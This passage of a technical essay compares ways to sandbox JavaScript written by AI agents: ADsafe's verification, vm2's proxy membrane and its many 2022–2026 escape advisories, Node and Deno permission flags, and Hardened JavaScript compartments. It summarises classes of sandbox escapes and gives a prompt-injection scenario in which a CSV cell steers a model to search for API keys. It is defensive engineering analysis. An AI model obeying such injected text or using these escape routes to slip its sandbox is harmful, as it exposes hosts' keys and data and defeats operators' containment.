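*ADsafety* (Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues) checked the actual library that ADsafe ran, about 1,800 lines of JavaScript, with a type checker. A type checker is a program that works out what kind of value each expression can produce. *Typed-Based Verification of Web Sandboxes* (Politz, Guha and Krishnamurthi, 2014) describes the method more fully.

The method gives a single type, `Untrusted`, to every value that a guest may hold. This type excludes the global object and raw DOM objects. The researchers then had to show that every program JSLint accepts contains only `Untrusted` values, and that every library function is safe to call with any such values and returns only such values. If both hold, the guest can never obtain a raw DOM object. The library needed 322 annotations and some light restructuring. The check took about 20 seconds, but the type checker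 could not check eleven lines.

| What ADsafe was meant to guarantee | Result |
|---|---|
| Guests cannot load new code | Proved, after repairs |
| Guests cannot get direct references to DOM objects | Proved, after repairs |
| Guests can change only their own part of the page | Beyond the method |
| Guests on the same page cannot communicate | False |

The last result came partly from Crockford, who supplied a counterexample and withdrew the claim. The type checker also exposed missing checks in the library. Many functions were written for plain text but didn't check whether a guest had passed an object instead, and the repair added a check to 18 functions. Another function let a guest reach a prototype shared with the rest of the page.

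One bug came from a mismatch between JSLint and the library. The library stored raw DOM objects under certain field names and relied on JSLint to stop guests from using those names. JSLint allowed some of them, so a guest could forge one of the library's internal objects and escape. JSLint was a style checker with security rules added later, and nobody had written down precisely which checks the library needed from it. With such an arrangement, an edit to either program alone can break the sandbox.

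Taly, Erlingsson and colleagues took a more automated approach in *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs* (2011). Their tool found another previously unknown flaw in ADsafe, which several groups had already examined, and verified that the repaired version confined its guests. According to Politz and colleagues, the flaw was an unchecked write that could again produce a forged internal object. They add that the tool assumed a stricter form of JavaScript than browsers were running and used a simplified model of JSLint. Their own analysis covered the more permissive language and found bugs that the tool had missed, including the one in JSLint. I therefore read "verified" in both studies as a statement about a particular model of the language and the checker.

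### AngularJS's expression sandbox

AngularJS, Google's framework for building web pages, lets developers put small expressions into page templates. Versions before 1.6 ran these expressions in a sandbox that was meant to block their access to dangerous objects. The sandbox had no security proof, and its history resembles n8n's. Google's *AngularJS expression sandbox bypass* records a series of public escapes, with patches in releases from 1.2.0 to 1.5.0. Google's bug bounty programme did not treat these escapes as vulnerabilities, because the sandbox was officially a way to keep application logic out of templates and "not a security feature".

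Developers treated the AngularJS sandbox as a security boundary, although it was not designed as one. AngularJS's security guide gives this as the reason for removing the sandbox in version 1.6, since anyone who controlled a template had always been able to run arbitrary JavaScript. AngularJS's record of the change also lists other benefits, including a smaller, faster library that is easier to maintain. The team told developers to prevent attackers from controlling templates. That was good advice for websites, but a host that runs an agent's code cannot follow it, because the agent writes the whole program.

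### The price of a sound check

A syntactic check can be sound if it admits only a small, defined language and someone has proved from the language's semantics what its programs can do. The proof must also cover any library code those programs call. If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, an agent cannot escape however many times it tries, but if an assumption is false, a single trick may work every time.

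The first drawback is that these subsets reject some harmless programs, which Rice's theorem makes unavoidable for any sound check on behaviour. Some rejections have nothing to do with security. Politz and colleagues show that JSLint rejected programs for having an unused variable, declaring a variable halfway through a function, or naming one `prototype`. Their type checker safely accepted all of these. Rejection is probably less of a burden for agents than it was for websites with years of existing code, because a model can read the error and rewrite a short script. Rewriting still takes time and tokens, and the model has to write in a dialect that may be rare in its training data.

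Rewriting accepts more programs but can make them slow. Maffeis and colleagues cite BrowserShield, an earlier system that rewrote whole web pages and made common operations such as assignment about a hundred times slower.

Maintenance is the larger problem. The semantics that Maffeis and Taly used ran to about 60 pages, and they proved their results by hand. Those proofs cover the third edition of the JavaScript standard. The next published edition was already out when the 2010 paper described Cajita, but the paper left that edition for future work. The CSV script uses `import`, `await` and `const`, none of which the third edition defines, so none of these proofs applies to it. Someone would have to extend the semantics, the checker and the proof, and do so again as the language grows. Odersky and colleagues avoid part of this work in Scala by building the restrictions into the compiler,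 but ADsafe and Caja had no such support from JavaScript.

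## Proxy barriers around host objects and the record of vm2

A host can let its agents write ordinary, current JavaScript by putting a barrier around its own objects instead of restricting the language. This avoids the need to define a subset of JavaScript or prove anything about its syntax. The best-known such barrier is vm2, a free Node.js library that many companies have used to run code they did not write.

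### Node's vm module

vm2 builds on `node:vm`, a module that comes with Node.js and runs code in a separate *context* of V8, the JavaScript engine inside Node.js. Each context has its own global object and its own copies of the intrinsics, so a guest that replaces the `push` method breaks only its own arrays. In an example from Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)*, the host has a variable `x` with the value 1 and creates a context in which `x` is 2. Guest code adds 40 to `x` and gets 42, while the host's `x` is still 1.

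The same page warns that the module "is not a security mechanism" and tells readers not to run untrusted code with it, although it seems to fit the CSV job. The new context has no `fetch` and no `process`, and the host could add just two functions, `readSales` for files in the `sales` folder and `writeSummary` for the one output file. An older version of the page, Node.js' *VM (Executing JavaScript)*, called a context a "sandbox" but added that the word implied no security guarantees.

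A context separates names but not references. The host created `readSales`, so the function's prototype chain leads to the host's intrinsics, and from those the guest can get to the rest of the host. The two functions would be good capabilities if the guest could only call them, but it can also look up their properties, which gives it far more authority than the host intended. vm2's documentation demonstrates an escape from `node:vm` in one line of code.

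### How a membrane works

A JavaScript `Proxy` is an object that stands in for another. When a program reads or changes one of its properties, or calls it as a function, JavaScript runs a handler that decides what happens. A *membrane* is a layer of proxies that wraps every object crossing between host and guest. Proxies were just emerging in JavaScript when Patrik Simek started vm2, nine years before he wrote about it in 2023.

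*JS Sandbox Fundamentals*, by cmdresearch, describes vm2 as combining a separate context, a membrane that works in both directions, and rewriting of the guest's source code. According to the *Design Document* for Salesforce's membrane, numbers, text and other simple values pass through unchanged, while objects, functions and arrays get a proxy on the receiving side. When an object returns to the side it came from, the membrane removes the proxy and delivers the original.

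With a membrane in place, the CSV script's call to `readSales` would go like this:

1. The script calls a proxy for `readSales` and passes the text `march.csv`, which goes through unchanged.
2. The handler calls the real function. Reading takes time, so the function returns a *promise*, an object that stands for a result that is not ready yet. The membrane wraps the promise.
3. If the read succeeds, the promise delivers the text of the file. If `readSales` returned an object with the file's size and date as well, the membrane would also have to wrap that object.
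4. If the file doesn't exist, the promise delivers an error object created by the host. The membrane has to wrap it before the script's error handler receives it.

Even this small interface has several crossings, and JavaScript has many more. A guest can pass the host a function, which the host calls with its own objects. Node.js can raise an error on the host's side while guest code is running. Some errors reach the guest without passing through a proxy's handler, so vm2 rewrites the guest's `catch` blocks to check each error before the guest's code can use it.

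If a membrane misses one of these crossings, the guest receives an unwrapped host object. Nothing intercepts what the guest does with that object, so the guest can follow its ordinary links to other host objects, which also arrive unwrapped, until it reaches one with the host's full authority. A single missed crossing can therefore defeat vm2 completely, even if vm2 wraps every other object correctly.

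### Popularity and the breakouts of 2022 and 2023

*The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* (Vonblankenburg, 2023) reports that more than 200,000 GitHub projects used vm2 by 2023. The vm2 documentation then described it as "immune to all known methods of attacks", which is true of any sandbox once its maintainers have patched every known attack.

Vonblankenburg counted eight vm2 security advisories in the year to July 2023 and none in the eight years before. But vm2's *Releases* page mentions a fix for "breakouts in VM" in version 3.9.4, some time before the first of these advisories, and users had asked the maintainers to document security fixes and set up a proper way to report flaws. Better reporting probably explains some of the rise.

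A vm2 flaw named SandBreak let an attacker run code on the host machine. It got the maximum severity score of 10 in October 2022, according to *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Sandbox* (2022), an alert from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA. The agency published three more alerts in the spring of 2023: *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Library* on 10 April, *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library* on 20 April and *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Sandbox Library* on 19 May. These covered four more breakouts, each scored 9.8. The maintainers patched all of them.

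On 23 May 2023 SeungHyun Lee of KAIST, a South Korean university, reported another problem, and this time the maintainers had no patch. In vm2's discussion thread *Discontinued*, the main maintainer, who goes by XmiliaH, wrote that the flaws could not be fixed "without changing the whole sandboxing strategy". Node.js intercepts some calls that the engine would otherwise handle natively. When a guest triggered one of these calls, Node.js handled it in its own code, which vm2 could not control, so the arguments never got a proxy.

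One user in the thread asked whether rejecting programs that contained certain strings would help. XmiliaH replied that it would not, because there were many other ways to make the same calls. Another user asked how such flaws could surface only after years of work, and XmiliaH guessed that nobody on the project had looked into those cases.

Simek announced the end of vm2 on 11 July 2023, according to the *Warning* from CCB, Belgium's cybersecurity centre. The centre counted two critical flaws that would stay unpatched. In a farewell letter, Simek blamed the growing complexity of Node.js and described "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible". He advised users to move to isolated-vm, which runs guest code in a separate instance of the JavaScript engine.

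### Revival and the flaws of 2026

vm2 came back on 24 October 2025 with version 3.10, according to Versio.io's *vm2 releases, versions & end-of-life (EOL) dates* (2026). heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reports that Simek titled the change "Resurrection" and gave no reason for it. Many projects had never left. When 3.10 was still the newest version, Snyk, a security company, counted 1.12 million downloads a week.

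In January 2026 the maintainers disclosed the revived project's first critical flaw, with a severity score of 9.8. vm2 has to check the functions that a guest attaches to a promise, because those functions may receive host objects. It checked them for its own promises but not for built-in ones. Version 3.10.2 added the missing check, and 3.10.3 soon added more fixes against escapes.

CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* (2026) reported thirteen critical flaws in vm2 on 8 May and urged users to install version 3.11.2. Another summary, reposted in NJIT's *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution*, counted a dozen. Not all of these flaws were still open in May. OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry published on 4 May, describes an escape that version 3.10.5 had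 fixed in February.

More advisories for vm2 followed. OSV's *CVE-2026-47140* (2026), published on 12 June, has a severity score of 10. The release that fixed it, 3.11.4, closed ten advisories, according to vm2's *Changelog*. On 27 September OffSeq (2026), a threat intelligence service, described a way around vm2's limits on which outside modules a guest may load. The flaw affects every version before the one released on 8 September, which was still the newest in mid-November.

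Simek's project released 18 versions of vm2 in the eleven months after the revival, compared with 20 in the whole 3.9 series, which ran from August 2020 to May 2023. A host that uses vm2 has to install updates at this faster pace.

### The 2026 advisories by class

vm2 has two modes. `VM` gives the guest JavaScript's built-in objects and little else, whereas `NodeVM` also lets it load whichever modules the host permits. Many of the flaws affect only `NodeVM`.

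GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* has 45 entries for 2026. The true total is higher, since the list lacks some flaws that OSV records, including the one from 12 June. The table below groups the 45 entries by main cause. Several would fit in two rows, so the counts are approximate.

| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| A check or an earlier fix covered one route of several | 15 |
| A blocked module or file was available under another name or path | 7 |
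| A wrapped host object had methods that kept the host's authority | 7 |
| A dangerous module was missing from a denylist | 4 |
| The membrane passed on a host object, or a change to one, that it should have stopped | 4 |
| A new runtime feature opened a route | 3 |
| An option or default setting gave the guest too much | 3 |
| Other (a time limit, and a keyword test) | 2 |

The largest group resembles n8n's series of repairs. Node.js gives special meaning to certain property keys, and vm2 blocked only two of the nine dangerous ones. After the maintainers extended the block, a later entry reported two more keys that a newer version of Node.js had added. vm2's limit on memory allocation also covered the obvious functions but missed two others that allocate memory in the same way. OSV's *CVE-2026-24120* reports that the fix for a 2023 flaw was insufficient, and GitLab records a way around the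 fix for another 2023 flaw.

The denylist failures were omissions, the expected weakness of denylists. A host can allow all of Node.js' built-in modules with a wildcard and then block the dangerous ones, and vm2 also blocks some itself. vm2's list left out the standard module for starting other programs, although it blocked other modules that can do the same. The June flaw involved two more omissions. Snyk classifies one of these flaws under the standard label "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs".

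Even a complete list of dangerous modules would not have been enough, because Node.js offers some of the same powers under several names. Hosts that blocked the public network modules left private ones available, and hosts that blocked the file module left its promise-based version available. A few related entries concern allowlists, where vm2 could accept a package because its name began with the name of an approved one.

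The flaws in read-only wrappers are the most relevant to capabilities. When a host permits a built-in module, vm2 gives the guest a read-only wrapper around it. The guest cannot change the module's properties, but the module's functions still run as host code. In one entry, a guest with access to the module for encrypted connections could change which certificate authorities the whole host process trusted. In two others, modules for cryptography and databases could load compiled code into the host. The wrappers stopped the guest from changing the objects, but the guest's authority came from calling them. The same is true of the message log in Van Cutsem's lecture, although these modules can do far more than add a line to a log.

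New runtime features are the main cause of only three entries, but they contribute to several others. WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that JavaScript engines can run, gained ways to interact with promises that vm2 did not handle. vm2 removed the two features responsible, and another escape route appeared on Node.js 26. A different escape came from a change in how the engine optimises promises. OSV's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026), which is not on GitLab's list, involves a recent type of error object. In each case, vm2 could have covered everything that existed when its code was written and still have been exposed after a Node.js upgrade.

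The keyword test is a pattern filter inside the membrane. vm2 normally parses the guest's code so that it can rewrite the risky parts. To save time, it first searched the text for three keywords and skipped the analysis if it found none. But code without the keywords also needed rewriting, because otherwise it could use a variable that vm2 reserved for itself and that held some of its internal security functions. On 8 May GitLab's *GHSA-2cm2-m3w5-gp2f* (2026) reported that a fix for access to the same variable was incomplete.

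### When the maintainers consider vm2 suitable

vm2's current documentation no longer claims immunity. It describes an airtight sandbox inside one process as "extremely difficult" and states that "New bypasses will likely be discovered in the future." The same text appears on vm2's repository page. For code from completely untrusted sources, the maintainers strongly recommend something with stronger isolation, such as a container or a separate process with limited permissions.

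The maintainers of vm2 still consider it an option for hosts that need close, fast interaction between guest code and host objects. The guest code should then come from a relatively trusted source, such as an internal tool or a plugin from a vetted author. The host should add other layers of protection, such as network isolation and limits on file access, and its owner should accept the risk and watch for updates.

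An agent's script does not clearly meet the condition about trust, because prompt injection can steer even a reputable company's model. vm2 could reasonably serve as one layer against careless code, but if the host reads files or web pages from strangers, the maintainers' advice suggests using something other than vm2.

The vm2 documentation warns that a sandbox becomes more fragile with every module the host allows, and that hosts should not treat the wildcard setting as a sandbox at all. It also acknowledges that vm2 alone does not reliably stop a guest from blocking or crashing the host, though AlHamdan and Staicu include both protections among their four goals for a sandbox.

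### How much the number of advisories means

Forty-five advisories in a year is a lot, but the count is a poor measure of how vm2's security compares with that of other sandboxes. Researchers look harder for flaws in popular software, because an escape from a library with a million weekly downloads matters more to them than an escape from one that nobody uses. An obscure sandbox may have no advisories because nobody has looked for flaws in it. The revival probably raised vm2's count too, because people have more reason to report a flaw when somebody will fix it.

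Some weaknesses also appear several times. For example, the option that lets a guest create its own sandboxes accounts for three entries, which are the original flaw and two ways around later checks. Other entries are less serious than the word "escape" suggests, because some let a guest crash the host or exceed a time limit, and many work only if the host has permitted a particular module.

The causes of the flaws are better evidence than the total. Scrutiny explains why people found fifteen incomplete checks and fixes in one year, but it doesn't explain why the flaws existed. The same kind of mistake kept returning even though the maintainers paid attention to security and knew about the problem. They had written down rules that the code was supposed to obey, and two of the entries describe places where it broke them.

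### Whether the record condemns every in-process sandbox

One reading of this history is that nobody should run untrusted JavaScript in the same process as a host. A narrower reading is that the mistake was starting with full authority and trying to remove the dangerous parts.

The module flaws support the narrower reading. About 24 of the 45 entries depend on how `NodeVM` handles modules and files, so a host that lets the guest load nothing avoids all 24 or so. The CSV script could run under that restriction because it needs two functions and no modules. In the 2023 thread, one user reported that none of the published exploits worked after they cut the guest's globals down to `Array` and `Object`. That is encouraging, but the user tested only known attacks, and vm2 itself used to block the attacks known at the time.

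The other 21 entries are harder to dismiss. They include the January flaw and escapes that worked in the default `VM` mode on Node.js 26, where the guest had no modules and no host objects. If "full authority" means the names in the guest's global scope, vm2 did not start from it in those cases. But vm2 was still subtracting from the set of objects the guest might reach, because the host's powerful objects were in the same memory, Node.js' own code kept creating more of them while the guest ran, and the membrane had to catch each one.

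A short allowlist does not solve this by itself. SCI, an interpreter for the language Clojure, gives guest code a limited set of functions and no file access by default. But in *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe*, its maintainer, Borkent, warns against relying on SCI's sandboxing in Node.js. Some permitted functions can read any property of a JavaScript value, and the values are ordinary host values, so guest code can follow their properties to more powerful objects. Hugging Face's Python executor had the same weakness with approved packages.

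The record is therefore strong evidence against in-process sandboxes in which a single missed object gives the guest all of the host's powers. It is much weaker evidence against a design whose built-in objects carry no authority, because a guest that obtained one by mistake would gain little. vm2 never worked that way, so its failures cannot settle whether such a design is secure. Some of its flaws would still affect that design, however. For example, a host that gives a guest the whole cryptography module lets it load compiled code, whatever kind of sandbox surrounds the guest.

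A sandbox that starts a program with no outside access also depends on its runtime being secure. A WebAssembly program can call only the outside functions that its host supplies, but The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reported in October that bugs in the compiler of Wasmtime, a popular WebAssembly runtime, could let programs escape the sandbox.

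## Removing ambient authority

vm2 gave guest code its own global scope, but one missed crossing was enough to bring the host's full powers within reach. A host that removes ambient authority goes further. Guest code starts with a global scope that gives it no access to files, the network, other programs or modules, and nothing it can reach from that scope leads to them. The host then has no need for a list of forbidden operations. A guest can use the word `fetch` as often as it likes, because in its scope the word refers to nothing.

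Emptying the global scope is fairly easy. Most of the difficulty lies in the objects and syntax that JavaScript provides without any global name.

### Permission flags in Node.js and Deno

A simpler and weaker version of the strategy applies to a whole process. Using Node.js's `--permission` flag, the owner could start the CSV script like this:

```sh
node --permission --allow-fs-read=sales --allow-fs-write=summary.txt sum.js
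```

The script can now read one folder, write one file and send nothing over the network, which is far better than the default. But Node.js does not list environment variables among the resources it restricts, so the script can still read any API keys stored in them. Node.js also follows symbolic links (file entries that point to another location) even when they lead outside the permitted folder.

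Deno is another JavaScript runtime built on the V8 engine. According to Deno's *Security and permissions*, a program can't use files, the network, environment variables or other programs until the user allows it, and the user can limit most permissions to one folder, one website or one variable. The same two file permissions would therefore keep the script away from the keys. However, ordinary `import` statements can fetch modules from the network without permission. For untrusted code, the documentation recommends restricting Deno to modules it has already downloaded.

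Neither runtime can divide these permissions among pieces of code on the same thread. An agent's host program usually needs the network and an API key to reach the model, so a script run on the host's thread gets access to both. A script in its own process still shares its permissions with every library it imports. The flags limit the process's authority, but what remains is still ambient, because any code in the process can write `summary.txt` just by naming the file.

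*NodeShield* (2025), which presents a system for giving each Node.js package its own permissions, criticises both runtimes on this point. *GHunter* (2024) describes a consequence, which is that Deno's permissions don't stop attacks that tamper with shared prototypes to make a program's existing code misbehave. If that code can use a resource, the user must already have granted the program some access to it.

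Deno can run code in a *worker*, a separate thread, with fewer permissions than the main program. For completely untrusted code, its documentation recommends combining a worker, limited permissions, the operating system's sandboxing and a virtual machine. Permission flags suit the CSV script if it runs alone in a process, but a host that runs guest code close to its own objects needs to divide permissions more finely.

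### Hardened JavaScript and its place in the standard

Hardened JavaScript, also called SES, divides authority by *compartment*. A compartment is an evaluator with its own global scope, which holds only JavaScript's harmless built-ins and whatever the host adds. *SES*, the README of the `ses` package, says that the package "starts where the Caja project left off". The package is a *shim*, a library that adds a proposed language feature to engines that don't have it. Endo, the project behind the package, names two organisations that rely on it: Agoric, which runs programs on a blockchain, and MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet. Both use it to run third-party code in systems that handle other people's money.

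The JavaScript standard still has no compartments. According to *proposal ses*, the design comes from an interface that Moddable built into XS, its JavaScript engine. Farias's proposal *Compartments* reached Stage 1 at TC39, the committee that develops the language, in April 2020. Stage 1 means the committee considers a problem worth exploring, and a feature enters the standard at Stage 4. Kowal (2022), in *TC39 Compartments on Matrix*, hoped to have a version ready for Stage 2 within about one meeting. The proposal was still at Stage 1 in November 2025, and its text had not changed since December 2022.

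Work has continued outside the proposal. In the forum thread *What is the current status of SES, tinySES and Jessie?*, a member of the group behind the older SES proposal calls that proposal "very stale" and refers readers to the code of Endo and XS. The group was also trying to get the module-loading part into the language separately. A host on Node.js therefore still has to get compartments from a library, which must do in JavaScript what an engine could do internally. This causes much of the complexity described below and at least two of the flaws.

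### How a compartment evaluates code

Running a guest program takes five steps.

1. The host loads `ses` and calls `lockdown()`, which freezes the intrinsics. The host has to trust any code that ran before this call.
2. The host creates a compartment, which gets a new global object. The host can add endowments to it.
3. The host passes the program's text to the compartment. SES searches the text for a few constructs that it can't control in any other way, and rejects the program if it finds one.
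4. SES runs the program in strict mode, a stricter variant of JavaScript, inside a scope guarded by a proxy. When the program uses a name that it hasn't defined, the proxy looks for that name on the compartment's global object and nowhere else.
5. If the program is a module, SES passes each of its imports to a table or function that the host supplied. The host decides what the name of a module refers to, and if it supplied nothing, the import fails.

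In ordinary JavaScript, a plain function call can set `this` to the real global object, which lets code bypass the compartment. Strict mode prevents the bypass by making `this` undefined in such a call. FBJS had to rewrite every use of `this` to deal with the same problem.

Agoric's *Hardened JavaScript* lists what programmers will and won't find in a compartment by default.

| Kind of name | Examples | In a new compartment |
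|---|---|---|
| Standard built-ins | `Array`, `JSON`, `Promise` | Present |
| Host objects with authority | `process`, `require`, `setTimeout` | Absent |
| Host objects without authority | `Buffer`, `URL`, `TextEncoder` | Absent |
| Sources of time and randomness | `Date.now`, `Math.random` | Disabled |

Some of the missing host objects are harmless but aren't part of the language, so a model trained on Node.js programs will sometimes try to use one and get an error. Time and randomness are disabled because programs could use them to communicate. Two guests that share a random number generator, for example, can each detect when the other has drawn a number. A clock also helps a guest infer what other code in the process is doing.

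The maintainers claim that if `ses` and its dependencies work correctly, a guest with no endowments can't perform input or output or measure time, and the only object it can change at the start is its own global object. The guest can still run forever or use unlimited memory, so SES doesn't meet AlHamdan and Staicu's goals of keeping the guest from blocking or crashing the host.

### Powerful objects without names

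Hiding names isn't enough, because code can also get objects through ordinary syntax. When a program defines a function, JavaScript links it to a shared prototype, which refers to a function constructor. In an unmodified engine, any code that this constructor creates runs in the real global scope, where everything the host tried to hide is still available. Asynchronous functions and generators (functions that can pause) have separate constructors with no global names, so a host can't remove them by deleting names.

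SES replaces the constructors on these shared prototypes with dummies that only throw errors. Each compartment also gets its own version of `Function`, which runs new code inside that compartment. A guest can still generate code, but that code has no more authority than the guest.

An earlier library, realms-shim, shows what can go wrong without this replacement. As Warner (2019) explains in *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security*, the library could create a second *realm*, a complete set of intrinsics, for guest code. SES then froze that second set but left the original one, with its powerful constructors, mostly untouched. The library's own code ran in the original realm, so any object it accidentally passed to a guest could lead back to the host's full authority. In one flaw, the library passed the guest an ordinary record created in the wrong realm. In another, it relied on an array from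 the guest to behave normally.

The developers fixed the two flaws reported in early October 2019, but XmiliaH, vm2's main maintainer in 2023, soon found more. The developers then retired the library. Its successor has only one set of intrinsics, which it freezes and makes powerless before any guest runs. If the host's code leaks a built-in array method to the guest, the guest gains nothing, because it already has the same method.

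This design removes a large part of the problem that defeated vm2, whose membrane had to stop every host intrinsic from crossing. Enclave, a sandbox built for AI agents, had the same problem. Attackers could use references to host objects to get around its block on function constructors, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25533 Detail*. But SES's `lockdown()` leaves `process` and `fetch` in the host's own global scope, and if the host accidentally gives a guest an object that leads to either of them, the guest can use it.

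### The scan for import expressions

A few constructs get authority from the engine without using a name or an object. The most important is the import expression, `import(...)`, which loads a module while the program runs. Because `import` is a keyword, there is no name for the proxy to look up, and the engine sends the request straight to the host's module loader. SES therefore scans the program's text with a regular expression and rejects anything that looks like an import expression.

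This is a pattern filter inside an object-capability system, and it has the familiar drawbacks. SES refuses a program even if only a comment looks like an import expression. Socket's *@endo/evasive-transform* documents a tool, published by Endo, that rewrites such comments beforehand. Endo's developers had also used regular expressions to get harmless imports past the scan. When they added support for import expressions to another tool, naugtur (2025) proposed a rewrite based on the syntax tree as the only method that would preserve a program's meaning. SES also rejects some direct uses of `eval`, but *SES EVAL REJECTED* describes that check as unnecessary for safety, and hosts can turn it off.

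Safety depends on the import scan, which failed in 2023. MITRE's *CVE-2023-39532* (2023), published on 8 August, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. A guest could reach the host's module loader even from a compartment with no endowments. The patch in GitHub's *GHSA-9C4H-3F7H-322R* (2023) confirms that the fault lay in the scan, since it changes only one regular expression outside the tests. The old pattern exempted calls to harmless methods named `import`, but the exemption also covered one form of real import expression.

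On a web page, a normal browser policy on where code may come from would probably have contained most of the damage. But on Node.js, the flaw gave a guest "a clear path to arbitrary execution", and the maintainers knew of no remedy except the patch, which they released for six version series.

The advisory describes an unsurprising failure of a pattern filter, in which an exception for harmless code let harmful code through. It is more awkward for object-capability confinement. Some JavaScript syntax carries authority without any reference, and a library can't remove that syntax, so an empty global scope gave no protection in this case. Anyone who runs `ses` on Node.js therefore depends on the filter as much as on the compartment.

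The filter has a much easier task than n8n's or Cursor's. It looks for one keyword, which a program can't assemble from strings as it runs. If the guest later turns text into code, the same scan checks that text. The maintainers can also let the filter reject some harmless code, as it does when a match appears in a comment. A sound check is realistic under these conditions. If an engine supported compartments natively, it could send each import expression to the compartment's own loader, and the scan would be unnecessary.

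### Other flaws and reviews

In July 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Ses package* had entries for 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025, but none for 2026. The severities below come from Kodem's *ses vulnerabilities*.

| Year | Severity | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Critical | realms-shim, the retired library |
| 2022 | Low | Freezing of one kind of array |
| 2023 | Critical | The scan for import expressions |
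| 2025 | High | The proxy that hides names |

The 2025 flaw is the most relevant here because it was in the mechanism that is supposed to remove ambient authority. GitHub's *GHSA-H9W6-F932-GQ62* (2025) explains that when the proxy didn't find a name on the real global object, it let the engine search the surrounding scope. The maintainers did this so that a program with a misspelled name would get a helpful error, and they assumed that the surrounding scope contained nothing else. On web pages, it can also contain variables declared by the page's own scripts, which guests could then read.

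Since version 1.12.0 the proxy has blocked that search for every name. As a side effect, reading an unknown name now produces `undefined` instead of an error. This matters little to a human programmer, but an agent relies on error messages to correct its code, and a misspelled variable in the CSV script might now lead to a wrong total with no warning.

The flaw affected every version of `ses` before 1.12.0, so two reviews in 2021 must have covered code that contained it. In June, three outside engineers examined the package for four weeks and found no previously unknown vulnerabilities. Their only code change dealt with a known problem in an old Node.js module. In July, MetaMask led a joint bug hunt that found no critical flaws. The README still lists a further review as planned for mid-2022. These reviews make obvious mistakes less likely but are weak evidence that no subtle ones remain.

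SES's four advisories in about seven years are still a much better record than vm2's 45 in 2026 alone. The comparison isn't quite fair, since vm2 tries to support much more of Node.js and may attract more researchers. But SES protects wallets and blockchain programs, and Agoric pays for reports of flaws, so people have had good reasons to attack it.

Later versions of JavaScript are another source of risk. The maintainers base their claims on an engine that conforms to the 2021 language standard and has no extra syntax that exposes a mutable object. Current versions of Node.js implement later editions of the standard. New syntax may be safe, but someone has to check it, much as vm2's maintainers have to check new runtime features.

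### The CSV script in an empty compartment

The CSV script fails in an empty compartment before it reads any data, because its first line imports Node.js's file module and the host hasn't supplied a loader. Removing that line wouldn't help, because `readdir` would no longer be defined. The agent would also have to move the script's `await` expressions into a function, since the shim's module format doesn't yet support them at the top level.

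A program in such a compartment can still calculate:

```js
import 'ses';
lockdown();

const compartment = new Compartment();
compartment.evaluate('typeof fetch');           // "undefined"
compartment.evaluate('[120, 80, 45].length');   // 3
```

The maintainers call guests like these "glorified calculators". If an instruction in a cell of `march.csv` had led the model to write a program that looks for API keys, that program could not read the keys or `march.csv` itself, however cleverly the attacker had worded the instruction.

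For this job, the host could read the files itself, put their contents into the compartment as plain text, and write the resulting total to `summary.txt`. Text carries no authority, so the guest still could not open a file. The host should accept only a number or text as the result, because reading a property of an object from the guest can run the guest's code. This works only if the host knows in advance which files the guest will need. If the guest has to choose which file to open next, the host must give it an object that can open files.

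## Freezing the built-in objects

The host and guests can safely share one set of intrinsics only if none of them can change those objects. Hardened JavaScript therefore freezes the intrinsics and lets programmers freeze their own objects too.

### What a replaced method can do

A program that replaces a shared built-in method can steal data from other programs as well as break them. Agoric gives the example of a function that changes a user's password and calls the array method `includes` to check that the new password isn't on a list of old ones. If other code has replaced `includes` with a version that also sends its argument over the network, the new password leaks, even though the function itself contains no mistake. In object-capability terms, the other code has obtained a password that nobody gave it. A host that checks file names against an approved list might well use `includes`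 too.

If guests can change the intrinsics, they can also communicate through them without involving the host, as FBJS applications could on Facebook. One guest can store a message as a property of `Array.prototype`, and another can read it there.

### Repairs before the freeze

Once a program freezes an object, no code can add, remove or change its properties. SES's `lockdown()` freezes the prototypes of arrays, functions and plain objects, along with everything reachable from them. After that, trying to replace `includes` throws an error.

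Some built-ins would still be unsafe, because they reveal information or break the rules about frozen objects. `lockdown()` therefore repairs them first. Besides replacing the function constructors, it makes these changes by default, according to Agoric:

| Built-in | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The `compile` method of regular expressions | It can alter a frozen regular expression | Deleted |
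| Old properties such as `RegExp.lastMatch` | They reveal text that other code has just matched | Deleted |
| Locale methods such as `toLocaleString` | Results depend on the machine's language and region | Replaced with generic versions |
| Stack traces on error objects | They reveal which functions called the code | Hidden from programs where the engine allows it, but shown in the console |
| Node.js' old `domain` module | It lets isolated programs communicate through promises | Blocked |

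The `compile` method matters because proxies rely on frozen objects never changing, and a single exception could undermine other guarantees.

Two of the repairs could confuse an agent. If the CSV script formats its total with `toLocaleString()`, the summary will show 1234567 instead of 1,234,567, and there will be no error to indicate the cause. When a script fails, the model can no longer use the error object to find the faulty line. The host can get the trace from the console or choose a setting that leaves traces visible.

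### A counter with and without hardening

`lockdown()` covers only JavaScript's own objects. For objects that the programmer makes, SES provides `harden()`. Suppose the host runs two guests on different folders and gives both of them a counter, so that it can show how many files they have finished. This example adapts a counter from Agoric:

```js
import 'ses';
lockdown();

const makeCounter = () => {
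  let count = 0;
  return {
    add: () => { count += 1; },
    read: () => count,
  };
};

const plain = makeCounter();
plain.add();
plain.read = () => 0;
plain.read();              // 0, although the count is 1

const hardened = harden(makeCounter());
hardened.add();
hardened.read();           // 1
hardened.read = () => 0;   // throws a TypeError
```

Either guest can break the plain counter for everyone, perhaps by accident. A guest given the hardened counter can only call its two methods as the host wrote them.

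JavaScript's own `Object.freeze` freezes only the object passed to it. `harden()` also freezes everything reachable from that object through properties and prototypes, including the functions `add` and `read`, which are objects too. This can have side effects, such as hardening a class when you harden one of its instances.

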